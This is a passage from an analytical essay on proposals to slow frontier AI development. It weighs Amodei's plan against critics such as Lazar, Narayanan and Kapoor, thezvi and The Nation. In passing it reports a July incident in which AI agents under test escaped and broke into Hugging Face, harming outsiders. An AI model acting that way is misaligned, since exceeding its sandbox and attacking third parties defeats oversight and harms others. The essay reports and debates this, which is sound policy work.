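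They add that every prominent incident involved models under test, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in models on sale with reasonable safeguards. They compare such tests with test flights, which push a prototype to its limits to find out how it fails. The comparison is fair, but when a test harms outsiders, the test has failed as well as the model. Hugging Face was outside the test and still suffered the break-in. This supports Amodei's principle that developers should assess risks before training and internal use, since a rule that applied only from release would have come too late.

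Amodei argues, against those who dismiss the incident, that the harm was small only because the agents' abilities were limited. He says a similar but more capable group could have done catastrophic damage, and that milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who co-wrote the 2023 reply on fast.ai, offers a way to judge conditional claims like the one about a more capable group. He thinks ethics can look ahead reliably as far as a "technological horizon", which includes the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI and society. On this view, researchers should ask what dangers a plausible extension of today's systems would create in today's institutions, and avoid predicting how everything will turn out.

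Amodei's claim about damage to computer networks does fairly well by this standard because it concerns agents much like existing ones, and security specialists already know how vulnerable the networks are. His date is less well supported because it depends on how quickly AI improves. Hubinger's figure does worse because, to estimate the chance of extinction within ten years, he has to predict what much more capable systems will do, how governments will respond and whether other safeguards will hold. July's events are evidence about only a small part of this.

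Lazar suspects that researchers can anticipate even transformative AI, which would rapidly change almost every part of society, because it will probably resemble current systems and come from the same companies. He admits that reasonable experts disagree. If he is right, researchers can usefully prepare for dangers such as a loss of democratic control over AI, even if they can't assign them probabilities.

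His best example is a present harm, discrimination by machine learning. It has been less severe than the research might have led people to fear, which he attributes largely to researchers who exposed the danger early and showed how to reduce it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without those warnings, and the Dutch tax authority used citizenship as an indicator despite them. But the example weakens the claim that anticipating future harms necessarily neglects today's victims.

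### Resilience without the extinction argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept much of the case for preparing for catastrophe but reject the claim that AI threatens human existence. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that warnings of extinction, though sincere, are wrong and hinder safety. They think AI amplifies dangers society already faces.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is how badly governments prepare for those dangers. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that might kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. Governments largely ignored the advice, and even after COVID-19 they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think preparation is worse in cybersecurity, because specialists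 rarely study how failures could spread across the whole internet. They consider Amodei's warning about the internet somewhat exaggerated, but worth studying.

This position suits a regulator who doubts the extinction argument, because backup systems for hospitals and benefit offices are worth having anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor also take Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk seriously, and note that fewer readers reach news sites because of chatbots.

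Narayanan and Kapoor are less persuasive about how warnings affect attention. The agent hacks produced few headlines. Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, attracted far more coverage when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that talk of extinction crowds out better-supported concerns. But by their own account, the hacks had received little attention before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't explain why. It may even have led some reporters to look at the hacks again.

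In a survey The Nation cites, 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but in Gallup polls only about half a per cent of people name AI or computer technology as the most important issue. Concern expressed in a poll therefore gives politicians little reason to spend money on preventing either catastrophe or present harm.

Supporters of a slowdown can answer that resilience takes time to build, and that pacing would provide that time. This is the strongest link between the two positions, and it is close to what Altman said in July. But the extra time helps only if someone uses it. If Anthropic trains a model six weeks later and hospitals do nothing in those six weeks, they will be just as vulnerable when the model arrives.

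thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants a much stronger slowdown. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful management will be enough for superintelligence. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread to its rivals through what he calls a "race to the top". thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". This criticism doesn't depend on doubting Anthropic's sincerity. If a company's safety standards and its speed both influence its competitors, the net effect could go either way.

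### Systems that do what they are told

A slowdown aimed at loss of control does nothing about people who deliberately use AI to do harm. The Nation argues that fear of uncontrollable AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys. It cites the journalist Yuval Abraham's 2024 report that the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to list people to kill in Gaza. According to Abraham, the military systematically struck these people at home, usually at night and with their families present. Better alignment would not have protected those families, since by this account the system did what its users wanted.

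The magazine takes the researchers' fears seriously. It calls AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons, and wants governments to nationalise AI companies and agree on rules against proliferation. It also wants people who use AI to commit war crimes to be punished. Nationalisation is an odd remedy for war crimes, because it would give the governments that command armies more direct control of the technology. Punishing the perpetrators addresses the harm more directly.

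Earlier in 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter against loosening restrictions on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Such refusals matter, but they don't cover a system like Lavender if a person approves each strike.

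The science writer in Prospect raises the separate problem of whose expertise counts. After Coxon's resignation, journalists tended to assume that the people who make AI know best what it will do to the world. The linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists treat critics outside the industry as mere sceptics, although understanding the power of technology companies takes many kinds of expertise. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, warns that rules built around a "future fantasy" lose sight of where power lies now.

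This is right about predictions of extinction, which depend on politics, biology and institutions as much as on software. An engineer who trains models has no special knowledge of how a government would respond to a cyberattack, but may be the only person who can explain how the July agents got out. A regulator should rely on company researchers to explain what a system did, and on a much wider group to judge what that would mean for society.

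### Who gains, who waits and who decides

If a slowdown works, the companies and public services that AI agents might attack would benefit first. Poor people who depend on those services could benefit most. Everyone would benefit if the slowdown also made a larger catastrophe less likely.

The people who lose most from a slowdown may be those waiting for a benefit it delays. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose AI would help find a treatment that saves 52,000 lives a year. If slower AI delayed the treatment by six weeks, 6,000 more people would die, and a two-year delay would raise that to 104,000. The true loss would probably be much smaller, because trials take up much of the time needed to develop a medicine and researchers could keep using existing AI. Still, sick people would bear the loss while healthy people gained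 safety. If those who gain from precaution should help pay for it, governments that want a slowdown could spend more on trials and existing treatments.

A slowdown gives people more time before a better model can do their jobs, though this helps only if someone uses the time to retrain them. But Anthropic's security measures may eliminate jobs at other companies. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by its AI model Claude, and that shares in software firms such as Salesforce and Adobe fell after Amodei described this.

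Harmful systems already in use would continue almost unchanged. A benefits office that scores claims with ten-year-old software doesn't need a new frontier model, so neither the training delay nor a 90-day wait would stop it from wrongly accusing families. The accord's controls cover frontier models, with an emphasis on cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Two provisions of Amodei's plan would help such families most, and they have little to do with pace. A federal law would leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies that followed it would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. Without the first provision, Congress might override measures such as California's ban on leaving dismissals to AI.

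The slowdown also doesn't seem to have taken staff away from work on present harms, at least at Anthropic. The company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and Mynavi News reports that they came mainly from teams that train and run its models. This is a better way to staff precautionary work than taking inspectors from welfare systems. A public regulator has no such teams, so it would need new money to run the tests Amodei proposes.

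Almost everyone who took these decisions worked for an AI company or the White House. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei wants society to have a say and thinks a slower pace would leave more time for public debate, but more time doesn't give anyone a vote. Embedded evaluators would be a clear improvement on a company's own word, but they too would look mainly for the dangers they had been asked to look for. If the law had them report to a public body that included benefit claimants, patients and workers, those people could ask about harms that an executive might not think of.
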